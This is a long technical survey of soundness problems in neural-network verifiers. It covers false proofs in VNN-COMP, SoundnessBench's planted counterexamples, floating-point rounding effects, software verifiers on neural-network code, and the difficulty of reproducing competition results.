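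Troxell and colleagues did find a source of false proofs in a separate test, where they set ε slightly above the exact radius so that a counterexample had to exist. One verifier, which they do not name, sometimes returned "holds" anyway. A network is robust only if none of the other classes can win, so the verifier has to check each of them. In a preliminary step that used mixed-integer programming, this verifier returned only the result for the last class it checked. If class 3 could win but class 9, the last one checked, could not, it declared the network robust.

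The bug appeared only when this step was switched on, an earlier alternative was possible, and the last one was not. The fix was to return "violated" as soon as one alternative proves possible, "holds" only after ruling out all of them, and "unknown" if some remain unresolved and none is known to be possible. The developers accepted the fix.

### Five measures of difficulty

Troxell and colleagues define a five-part difficulty profile to explain why verifiers time out, and they compute it without running a verifier. Several parts use the margin μ(x), the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.

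The smallest sampled margin, M, is the lowest value of μ(x) among inputs sampled from the region. A small positive M suggests that the region comes close to a counterexample, and a negative M means that sampling has found one.

The interval-bound gap measures how much of this margin a simple interval calculation loses. If L is the lower bound that intervals give for the margin, the gap is

G = (M − L) / (|M| + η),

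where η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The unstable fraction, U, is the number of unstable neurons divided by the total number of ReLU neurons. For smooth functions such as tanh, a neuron counts as unstable if its slope varies enough over its interval.

Local-region complexity estimates how many different linear pieces the margin has inside the region. Troxell and colleagues compute the gradient of μ at each sampled input, scale it and round its coordinates to a grid. They then take the logarithm of the number of distinct results.

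The effective gradient dimension estimates how many input coordinates the margin depends on. For a gradient g it is

(sum of the absolute values of g's coordinates)² / (sum of their squares + η),

averaged over the samples. A gradient of (4, 0, 0, 0) gives about 1, and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives about 4.

For the single pair with γ = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 + |x|. The smallest margin is 0.1 and the interval bound is 0, so the gap is about 1. The two neurons in the pair and the extra neuron that selects the larger output are all unstable, so U is 1. The gradient is either 1 or −1, which gives a local-region complexity of log 2 (about 0.69) and an effective dimension of 1.

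Troxell and colleagues use the profile to suggest causes for failures on the older benchmarks. The last 16 MNIST instances have interval-bound gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the others, which suggests that loose bounds are the cause. On Oval21, seven instances that at most two verifiers could prove all have an effective dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on MNIST. The fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out when the effective dimension was small.

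### Do the results carry over?

These networks may not resemble the ones people train for real tasks, and the results give some support to this objection. PyRAT was the best verifier on the paired-neuron instances but solved only eight of the 30 Oval21 instances. Marabou solved two of the 14 paired-neuron instances but came first on Oval21. NeuralSAT led on the exact-radius set but came last on the MNIST benchmark.

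Poor agreement is less of a problem if the aim is to test one component. A developer with a new branching method could use ReluSplitter's paired neurons to check whether it helps, then test it on trained networks. But a special-purpose fix could solve the constructed problems without helping elsewhere. The weights in each pair are exact negative multiples of each other, so a preprocessing step could probably find the pairs and restore the original neurons.

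The hardware is a more serious problem for the comparison between verifiers. Troxell and colleagues ran all five on a server with 32 CPU cores. Ladner and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT teams all chose machines with GPUs for VNN-COMP 2026. α,β-CROWN's third place on Oval21 is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on the hardware its developers recommend. The bug does not depend on speed, and GPUs would probably matter less for problems where each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, because even a thousandfold speed-up would allow only about ten more neurons.

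The profile only correlates with timeouts, and instances with high values may share some other feature that makes them hard. ReluSplitter is useful for checking this because it makes instances harder without changing the network's function. The smallest margin, local-region complexity and effective dimension depend only on the function, so they stay the same. The interval-bound gap also stays the same because the rewriting doesn't change the intervals.

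The remaining measure, the unstable fraction, can move in the wrong direction. In Li and Nguyen's example, two of the layer's three neurons are unstable before the rewriting, and four of seven are unstable afterwards. The number of unstable neurons doubles, but the fraction falls from 67% to 57%. Troxell and colleagues had considered using the number but chose the fraction to adjust for network size.

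## False proofs and networks with hidden counterexamples

In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou returned "holds" on every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and no entrant found a counterexample to any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) explain why in a footnote to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. Transformers multiply neuron values by each other and use softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. For these networks, Marabou computed bounds and then used Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to search for an input that violates the property. If Gurobi returned "infeasible", Marabou reported that the property held. But Gurobi could return "infeasible" even where a counterexample should have existed. The Marabou team credits the α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed the benchmark, with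 discovering the problem.

The published ranking places Marabou second, behind α,β-CROWN. Marabou's developers no longer trusted the results, but nobody had produced a counterexample, so the penalty for wrong answers did not apply under the rules.

Marabou's proofs were unsound, so they gave no reason to believe its answers. Most of those answers may still have been right, since α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the benchmark's 200 instances in 2026.

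When a benchmark's answers are unknown, detecting a false proof depends on a rival tool finding a counterexample. Rival tools are least likely to find one on the hardest instances, where a new proof is also most impressive. ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 raise the same problem.

### Planting a counterexample

Troxell and colleagues built networks that are meant to be robust, whereas Xingjian Zhou and colleagues trained the networks in *SoundnessBench* to contain a known counterexample that attacks do not find. A verifier that returns "holds" on such an instance is wrong, regardless of what other verifiers return.

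The counterexample has to be hidden because most verifiers run an attack first. If the attack succeeds, the verifier returns "violated" and never starts the part of the program that might contain the bug.

Each original input x₀ in the synthetic data is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with a random label from two classes. To plant a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues change every number by between 98% and 100% of ε, up or down at random, so the planted point lies near one corner of the permitted region. The region has about 34 million corners when the list has 25 numbers, and about 4 × 10²² when it has 75.

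Training then has two objectives that conflict. The network must misclassify the planted point, but classify everything else in the region correctly.

The usual loss for the first objective, cross-entropy, never stops rewarding a larger lead for the wrong class. A large lead makes the counterexample easier for an attack to find. Zhou and colleagues instead use a margin term. If s_true is the score of the original class and s_planted the score of the wrong one, the loss for that point is

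max(0, s_true − s_planted + λ), with λ = 0.01.

If the wrong class trails by 0.5, the loss is 0.51. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, the loss is zero and no longer changes the network's weights.

The second objective is adversarial training. In each round, a gradient attack searches the region around every x₀ for the input that comes closest to changing the class, and the network learns to classify that input correctly. Training on only the newest attack points did not converge, because correcting them often made the network misclassify earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the attack points from the last 300 rounds, which they call a perturbation window, and train on all of them at once. The total loss is the sum of the losses for the two objectives.

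Both additions were necessary. The experiments used four configurations of a small convolutional network, each with ten planted points and five training runs. Without the margin term, an average of at most 1.2 points stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it. No points stayed hidden when the window was one or ten rounds.

The finished benchmark has 26 networks with nine architectures, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues planted ten counterexamples in each network, then searched for them with a gradient attack, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted points. For two networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted points to an input that the network classifies correctly, and the averages were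 only 0.00026 and 0.00073. The benchmark also contains 260 instances with no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every answer is "violated".

### The bugs it exposed

Zhou and colleagues tested the 2024 competition versions of α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou, plus Marabou's 2023 version, with 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting on neurons and once on inputs. The table shows the number of false proofs, calculated from their percentages, with the figure for splitting on neurons first in each pair.

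| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

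No verifier gave a false proof on the other 21 networks. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 gave no false proofs, but neither can process the transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they shared a bug. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window across the image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so that successive windows never overlap. When they did overlap, it silently computed wrong bounds. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

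Agreement between verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. NeuralSAT would have confirmed α,β-CROWN's proofs on these networks. SuperSimple, the minimal entrant of 2026, uses the same library.

The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown. Its developers suspect its interaction with Gurobi's solver for quadratic problems, which would be consistent with the 2023 fault. If the benchmark had existed then, it could have exposed that fault before the contest.

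On the regular instances, the same bugs looked like better performance, and in an ordinary benchmark each would have put the faulty verifier in first place. Marabou 2023 returned "holds" on all 20 regular transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. On the 40 regular average-pooling instances, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned "holds" on 30 when they split on neurons, while PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved none. Zhou and colleagues mark these "holds" results as probably unsound.

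### How large a bug can go unnoticed

A verifier can produce a false proof only if it finishes. PyRAT proved none of the regular average-pooling instances, so it may have produced no false proofs there only because it ran out of time.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately added a bug to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that shrank the permitted region and all intermediate bounds by some fraction. The smallest fraction that produced a false proof ranged from 26% to 50% across four convolutional networks. Yet shrinking the region by 3% should be enough to exclude the planted counterexample, which lies within 2% of the region's edge. At smaller fractions, the verifiers presumably returned no proof because they could not settle the rest of the region in 100 seconds.

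In a second version, the altered verifiers discarded a random share of the new cases at each round of branching. The first false proof appeared when that share reached 38% to 45%. If every split creates two cases and the program discards a third of them, an average of 1.33 remain per split, so the number of open cases can keep growing until time runs out.

Zhou and colleagues take both experiments as evidence that the benchmark detects bugs. The experiments also imply that a verifier could ignore a third of its cases and still pass on these four networks. The benchmark has found serious bugs, but a verifier that passes it may still be unsound.

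### The 2026 version of the benchmark

VNN-COMP 2026 included a successor with 60 instances, two networks and an average of 150 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
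| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple's ordinary gradient attack still found none of the counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found most of them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and knew how such counterexamples are planted, but Vibecheck comes from a different group. Once a verifier can find the planted counterexamples, the benchmark no longer tests its proofs, because the verifier returns "violated" first. Zhou and colleagues expected this and suggest retraining the networks against each new attack.

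### What the wrong answers of 2026 were

The 2026 results list 1,135 wrong answers in the regular track under the contest's heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The total therefore includes both false proofs, which could lead someone to rely on an unsafe network, and "violated" answers without a valid counterexample. An answer of the second kind can occur even when the property really is violated, and it is much less dangerous because it is easy to detect.

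| Verifier | Wrong answers | safeNLP | SoundnessBench | SAT ReLU | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 | 0 | 42 | 252 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| ACT | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Agate accounts for 84% of the total, and its bug in reporting counterexamples probably explains most of that. Agate received no credit for any counterexample in the track, and it gave 661 wrong answers on safeNLP, where 662 instances have counterexamples. The bug can't explain everything, because on three benchmarks Agate gave more wrong answers than there were instances α,β-CROWN had left unproved. At least 14 of Agate's wrong answers must therefore be on properties that α,β-CROWN had proved, where Agate reported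 violations that did not exist.

The same kind of counting shows what some of ACT's wrong answers were. ACAS Xu has 47 violated instances, and ACT found valid counterexamples for 46 of them, which leaves only one on which it could have given a false proof. At least two of its three wrong answers there were therefore invalid claims of a violation.

ACT's other seven wrong answers are on a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, where 64 properties hold and eight are violated. ACT proved all 64 and found one valid counterexample, so the wrong answers are on the other seven violated properties. The published totals fit two explanations. ACT may have returned "holds" on all seven, which would cast doubt on its 200 transformer proofs, or it may have found counterexamples and reported them incorrectly.

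It is also unclear whether the wrong answers from NeuralSAT and nnenum are false proofs or faulty counterexamples. At least 58 of NeuralSAT's 86 wrong answers on safeNLP concern instances with a known counterexample, but each of these could be either fault. α,β-CROWN and CORA each gave one wrong answer, which is equally ambiguous. It would help if the organisers published separate totals for the two faults.

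SobolBox's two wrong answers were almost certainly false "holds" answers, since it bases "holds" on sampling rather than proof. Its "holds" answers were still usually right. Of the 204 that earned it points, 195 were on benchmarks where other verifiers settled every instance, so proofs exist for all 195. The other nine were on the image-generator benchmark, where α,β-CROWN, the contest's winner, proved only eight properties. SobolBox therefore earned points for at least one property that neither tool could prove.

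Five verifiers had no wrong answers: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v. Vibecheck is notable because Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. No rival's counterexample contradicted any of Vibecheck's 1,947 "holds" answers. This is good evidence that the answers are correct on instances where rivals could have found a counterexample if one existed, but much weaker evidence where every attack fails.

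### Proofs that another program can check

A more direct remedy is to have the verifier output a proof of each "holds" verdict that a separate, simpler program can check. The user then has to trust only the checker, no matter how complicated the verifier is or who wrote it.

For branch and bound, such a proof needs a list of the cases and a certificate for each. For the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1 and the property y ≤ 1.5, the verifier splits at x = 0. In the first case x is at least 0, so y = x. Adding this to the constraint x ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.5, the condition for a counterexample. The certificate lists the constraints to add and the multiplier for each, here 1 and 1. In the second case y = −x, and the constraint −x ≤ 1 leads to the same contradiction.

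The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole region, that every listed constraint belongs to the problem, and that the sums contradict the negated property. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or the multipliers. It would catch both bugs that Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced, because a discarded case leaves part of the region uncovered and a shrunken bound does not follow from the original constraints.

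For linear constraints, Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. The lemma covers ReLU networks once the verifier has fixed which neurons are on. The products and softmax functions in transformers need additional arguments, so the lemma alone could not have certified Marabou's results in 2023. The checker must also interpret the network independently, because a checker that used auto_LiRPA for average pooling would have accepted the false proofs.

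The proof grows with the search. A run that ends with a million cases needs a million certificates, and if each contains 10,000 multipliers of eight bytes, the proof takes up 80 gigabytes. Checking a certificate takes only multiplication and addition, but the checker has to do it for every case.

Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz published a method for producing such proofs in 2022. Barrett and Katz also develop Marabou. NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own work on generating and checking proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that a proof-producing method can test only the verifier it is tied to, whereas any verifier that supports the networks can run their benchmark. VNN-COMP does not yet collect proofs, so its results don't measure how much computation they take. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

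### How software verification handles the problem

SV-COMP, the annual competition for tools that verify ordinary software, already asks for evidence both when a tool claims a program is correct and when it claims to have found a bug. Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* describes two protections that VNN-COMP mostly lacks.

Every SV-COMP task comes with an expected answer, so the organisers can recognise a false proof even if no rival finds a counterexample. The 2026 edition had 36,402 such tasks for C programs. Expected answers can be wrong, so teams may challenge them, and the organisers exclude tasks that change late in the contest. In VNN-COMP's regular track, 160 of the 3,373 instances come from the two benchmarks designed to test correctness, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU. The organisers don't yet use the known answers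 as ground truth even for these instances, but they say they will explore doing so.

SV-COMP's verifiers also produce files called witnesses to support their answers, and separate programs called validators check these files. A violation witness describes how the program goes wrong, much as a counterexample does for a network. A correctness witness can contain invariants, which are statements that are true whenever the program reaches a certain point. Sixteen validators for C programs took part in 2026, and the competition analysed 229,118 witnesses from its verifiers. It also used 135 handcrafted witnesses to test the validators, which can have bugs too.

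A correctness witness is less complete than the proof in the two-neuron example. It contains useful facts, but the validator may still have to do much of the reasoning needed to confirm the answer. SV-COMP allowed 15 minutes of computing time for this until 2025 and now allows five.

The coverage is also incomplete. SV-COMP does not accept correctness witnesses for memory safety or for the absence of data races, where parts of a program interfere by using the same memory at once. It doesn't accept them in its main category for floating-point programs either, which use the same kind of arithmetic as neural networks.

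## Counterexamples at the edge of numerical precision

Most neural-network verifiers analyze networks as functions on real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. Single precision, the usual format for networks, keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and double precision keeps about 16.

Rounding makes the order of operations matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 4, 3, 3 and 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 10 and then 1,010, which is exact. If it starts with 1,000 and adds 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. The two 3s disappear in the same way, so the answer is 1,000. A neuron may add up hundreds of numbers, and a GPU splits such a sum among many units that work in parallel. The ONNX file format does not fix the order, so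 two programs can run the same network and get slightly different outputs.

Rounding can break a basic property of even a single function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation. With real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Single-precision numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so adding 1 to the larger x rounds the denominator up, and the quotient falls.

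### Two contradictory answers that both count

Take the two-neuron network from the start and add a small constant:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0.00005, for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose a network with input x and output y violates a property if y is at most 0. The true minimum of y is 0.00005, at x = 0, so the property holds, and one verifier proves it. A second verifier returns x = 0 as a counterexample. The organisers' program runs the network on this input and gets 0.00005. If the program allows a tolerance of 0.0001, it accepts the counterexample, and both verifiers' answers count as correct.

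The tolerance is reasonable because a verifier may find an input where its copy of the network gives −0.000001 but the organisers' copy, which adds in a different order, gives 0.000001. However, it also changes the problem from whether y can reach 0 to whether y can reach 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that under the rules of earlier contests, two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. Tolerances inside the verifiers cause similar problems, such as the false violations that Troxell and colleagues saw near the exact radius.

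A tolerance on the inputs can cause larger errors, because the network may magnify it. If ε is 1/255, a tolerance of 0.0001 lets each pixel move about 2.5% further than the property permits. If the output changes by up to 1,000 for each unit of change in the input, moving 0.0001 outside the region can change the output by up to 0.1.

### The 2026 check

For VNN-COMP 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They also ignore any output that the verifier reports, and run the network themselves on the submitted input, with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on a CPU. For a property that is violated when y is at most 0, the rule works like this:

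| Submitted input | Reference output | Points for the answer | Effect on a rival's "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the region | y ≤ 0 | 10 | Counts as wrong |
| In the region | 0 < y ≤ 0.0001 | 10 | None |
| In the region | y > 0.0001 | −150 | None |
| Outside the region | Any | −150 | None |

In the example, the second verifier's answer falls in the second row, a separate class called "correct with tolerance". Both verifiers therefore still earn 10 points, and one of them still earns them for a wrong answer. The improvement is that a near miss can no longer cost the other verifier 150 points for a correct proof. (The written rule is slightly inconsistent. It reserves "the regular score" for exact counterexamples, then says that the tolerance class received full points.)

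Some answers in the tolerance class may point to real violations. In the SAT ReLU benchmark, an exact counterexample has only zeros and ones as inputs. A search that returns 0.00001 instead of 0 has nearly found it, though the output narrowly misses the limit.

The organisers admit that the reference output is rounded and may differ from the real-number output that many verifiers reason about. Suppose the true minimum of y is 0.00000001 and ONNX Runtime computes −0.00000002. The counterexample then counts as exact, and a verifier that has correctly proved the property loses 150 points. Ladner and colleagues write that specifying the software and the tolerance makes such borderline decisions reproducible, but that the decisions still depend on the implementation.

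The reference environment also differs slightly for some tools, because the check runs on the CPU of the machine that each tool's authors chose. Three of the 13 tools ran on a different type of machine from the other ten, so the same input could fall in different rows of the table for different tools if the two processors round differently. In addition, the threshold of 0.0001 is not adjusted for the scale of a network's outputs. It is negligible for a network with outputs in the hundreds, but not for one whose class scores differ by a few thousandths.

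### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would produce in exact real arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, given the hardware, the precision and the order of operations. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

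The sum of 4, 3, 3 and 1,000, computed to three significant digits, is a decimal version of the example in their proof. A careful verifier uses interval arithmetic, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it adds the small numbers first, no rounding occurs, and its interval contains only 1,010. That is correct for real numbers, but a computer that starts with 1,000 rounds each partial sum back to 1,000, which lies outside the interval. If the property requires a sum of at least 1,005, the verifier will prove it even though it is false on that computer.

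If the verifier had also started with 1,000, its interval would have run from 1,000 to 1,030 and covered both results. Interval bounds are practically sound when they are computed in the order that the deployed network uses. If that order is unknown or varies from run to run, the verifier needs the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

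To test existing verification tools, researchers altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its accuracy is 98.11% in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. One altered version switched between these two figures on the same GPU and with the same software, depending on whether it received one image at a time or ten.

The experiment covered eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images with ε = 0.1. It used four kinds of altered network. The output of the first depends on numerical precision. The outputs of the other three depend on the order in which numbers are added, and each of these is harder for a verifier to catch than the one before. A verifier passed on an altered network if it certified none of the images.

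| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (all three configurations), GCP-CROWN | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The verifiers failed almost every test. MIPVerify, for example, certified 97 of the 100 images on three of the altered networks, the same number as on the original. Szász and colleagues attributed the four passes on the medium network to luck, since these verifiers use wider intervals and may happen to add terms in a different order.

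Most of these failures are correct answers by the verifiers' own standard, because the medium and hard networks classify normally in exact arithmetic and "holds" is therefore the right answer about the real-number network. The easy network misbehaves in exact arithmetic, and every verifier detected this. The clearest exception is β-CROWN at 32 bits. Szász and colleagues tested it on a network that misbehaves at 64 bits and, by design, in exact arithmetic too, so β-CROWN's proofs about that network were false even in exact arithmetic. β-CROWN ignores rounding errors in its own calculations, whereas DeepPoly and DeepZ widen their bounds to allow for them. Among current competitors, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but only when it runs on a CPU.

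Szász and colleagues built the altered networks on purpose, so their study does not measure how often ordinary trained networks lose their guarantees. They concede that these networks are "quite obvious to detect". The hard network behaved normally in all eight environments they tried. They argue that a verifier should reject it anyway, because nobody can easily list every order of addition a complex system might use. They do not offer a practically sound verifier, and expect that one would have to assume a good deal about the environment, ideally that it always computes in the same order.

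Their distinction also exposes a mismatch in VNN-COMP, where verifiers mostly prove properties of real-number networks but the organisers check counterexamples in floating point. If a benchmark network were robust in exact arithmetic but not in ONNX Runtime, a verifier that correctly proved it robust would lose 150 points once a rival submitted a counterexample.

### Verifying the program instead

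Another approach is to verify the program that computes the network, including its rounding. General software verifiers can do this in principle because they model each floating-point operation. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems about neural-network code in C. The problems range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property to be checked holds in 450 problems and is violated in 462. For the mathematical and activation functions, Manino and colleagues established the answers by trying every possible single-precision input.

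Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per problem.

| Software verifier | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 (41%) | 121 (13%) | 420 (46%) |
| ESBMC | 162 (18%) | 0 | 750 (82%) |
| Pinaka | 115 (13%) | 82 (9%) | 715 (78%) |
| PeSCo | 49 (5%) | 10 (1%) | 853 (94%) |
| CPAChecker | 37 (4%) | 0 | 875 (96%) |
| UAutomizer | 36 (4%) | 12 (1%) | 864 (95%) |
| 2LS | 14 (2%) | 0 | 898 (98%) |
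| DIVINE | 9 (1%) | 0 | 903 (99%) |
| Average | 11% | 3% | 86% |

Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were reports of violations that do not exist. The other ten were false proofs, all by PeSCo and all on networks that encode logic formulas.

Almost all the wrong verdicts came in the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread more evenly over the 900 seconds. A longer time limit would therefore probably add correct verdicts and few wrong ones, but it would not remove the existing wrong ones, which come from how the tools model the program. For example, CBMC lets most functions in C's mathematical library return an arbitrary value, sometimes within a plausible range, so it finds violations that the real functions rule out. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of these functions from the MUSL library, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25, while its correct ones fell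 only from 371 to 354. The same change increased CPAChecker's wrong verdicts from 0 to 17.

Network size is the other obstacle. Two of the categories, with 331 problems in total, come from VNN-COMP 2022 and use networks of at most 512 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of these problems and the other seven tools solved none. Tools that reason about real numbers handle networks with millions of parameters, so software verifiers cannot yet replace them.

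An earlier version of the benchmark has already led developers to change some of these tools. In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) ran six software verifiers on 607 properties, and all six gave many wrong verdicts relative to their correct ones. Developers fixed a large part of these errors before the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the software verification competition. On the newer set of 912 problems, the 2023 version of ESBMC gives 436 correct and 295 wrong verdicts, and the 2024 version gives 162 correct and none wrong. The 2023 version had a faulty algorithm that returned "safe" far too readily and was often right by chance. A score that counts only correct verdicts would therefore rank the repaired version far below the faulty one.

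### When the margin is large enough

A real-number proof is still useful for a deployed network if its margin is larger than the rounding error. Suppose a verifier proves that y is at least m throughout the region, and the deployed output is always within δ of the real-number output. The deployed output is then at least m − δ, which is positive if m is larger than δ.

Numerical analysis provides limits on δ. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, the rounding error is at most about

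(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of their absolute values),

whatever the order. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, that is about 0.0006, and the actual error is usually much smaller. Later layers can magnify the error, so a verifier would have to carry this limit through the whole network, as it does with its other bounds. On the altered networks of Szász and colleagues, rounding changes the class completely. A correctly computed δ would exceed any margin there, and the verifier would rightly refuse to certify them.

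The standard robustness property does not require a margin, however, so a verifier can stop as soon as its lower bound for the correct class's lead rises above zero. A user who wants protection against rounding could require a lead of at least 0.001, which is a slightly harder problem of the same kind. The lead needed depends on the number format. Rounding to single precision changes a result by at most about 0.000006%, but rounding to BFloat16, a 16-bit format that some specialised chips use, can change it by about 0.4%.

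Some evidence suggests that most known counterexamples are not borderline. When Manino and colleagues translated the VNN-COMP problems into C for NeuroCodeBench 2.0, they reran the counterexamples for 208 violated properties, and 206 were still violated. For the other two, none of the 11 available counterexamples worked in the C version. They had no comparable test for the 125 properties listed as holding, so they had to trust the real-number verifiers.

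## Rerunning a published result

To repeat a VNN-COMP result, you need the exact version of the verifier, its settings for each benchmark, the same type of machine, any commercial licences, and the benchmark files with their time limits. If any of these differs, the rerun may give a different number even if nobody has made a mistake.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the answers are right. A program that uses an unsound shortcut will normally use it again, so rerunning Marabou on the 2023 transformer benchmark would probably have produced the same unsound proofs.

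### The exact version of the code

In the results for 2026 that Ladner and colleagues published, 12 of the 13 teams list a commit, which identifies the exact version of every file in a code repository. The exception is the α,β-CROWN team, which keeps a separate repository for its entry, "only for reproducing competition results", and asks people to use the main version for everything else. The team also did this in 2022, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022).

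A frozen copy is necessary because the main version keeps changing, but it also preserves the bugs. Agate scored 0 in 2026, partly because a bug made its counterexamples invalid. Its developer has since fixed the bug, so the current version should do better, but rerunning the competition means running the listed commit, which should score 0 again.

Even when the verifier is installed from the same commit, it may run with a newer optimiser, GPU driver or numerical library than it did in the contest, unless the installation script specifies their versions.

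The listed commit may also be out of date. The one given for NeuralSAT is the same in 2026 as in the 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues. If both listings are correct, the same code came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, and its results on unchanged benchmarks would show how much two runs of one program differ. But the team may have reused the previous year's text. NNV's team seems to have done so, since its 2026 entry still lists three of that year's regular-track benchmarks under the extended track.

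### Machines and licences

Teams choose among three types of Amazon machine that cost about the same to rent:

| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU | Teams in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None | 3 |

A program can run at different speeds on machines that cost the same. PyRAT ran on the CPU machine in 2025 and on a GPU machine in 2026, so any change in its results could come from new code, new hardware or both. Its developers claim floating-point soundness only for CPU runs, so its 2026 proofs lack that guarantee. Rerunning the 2026 version on a CPU would restore the guarantee, but PyRAT would probably solve fewer instances in time.

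Researchers outside the competition often use other machines. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests an addition to α,β-CROWN, running each benchmark on a server with 96 CPU cores and an A100 GPU. On all four benchmarks, α,β-CROWN proved more properties and took less time on average with the addition. The comparison is fair because both versions ran on the same server, but neither version's count is comparable with a competition result.

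Licences are another obstacle. According to the teams' own entries, each of the top seven verifiers of 2026 needs a licence for at least some of its work. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright use the commercial optimiser Gurobi, although α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks. NNV and CORA need MATLAB, a commercial programming environment. PyRAT is closed source, but its owner, the French research organisation CEA, offers a free licence for academic research.

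The summary table in the 2026 report lists no licence for Vibecheck or Bright, which contradicts those teams' entries. The rules require each team's installation script to obtain any licences automatically, but a script can't obtain one for an outsider who isn't entitled to it.

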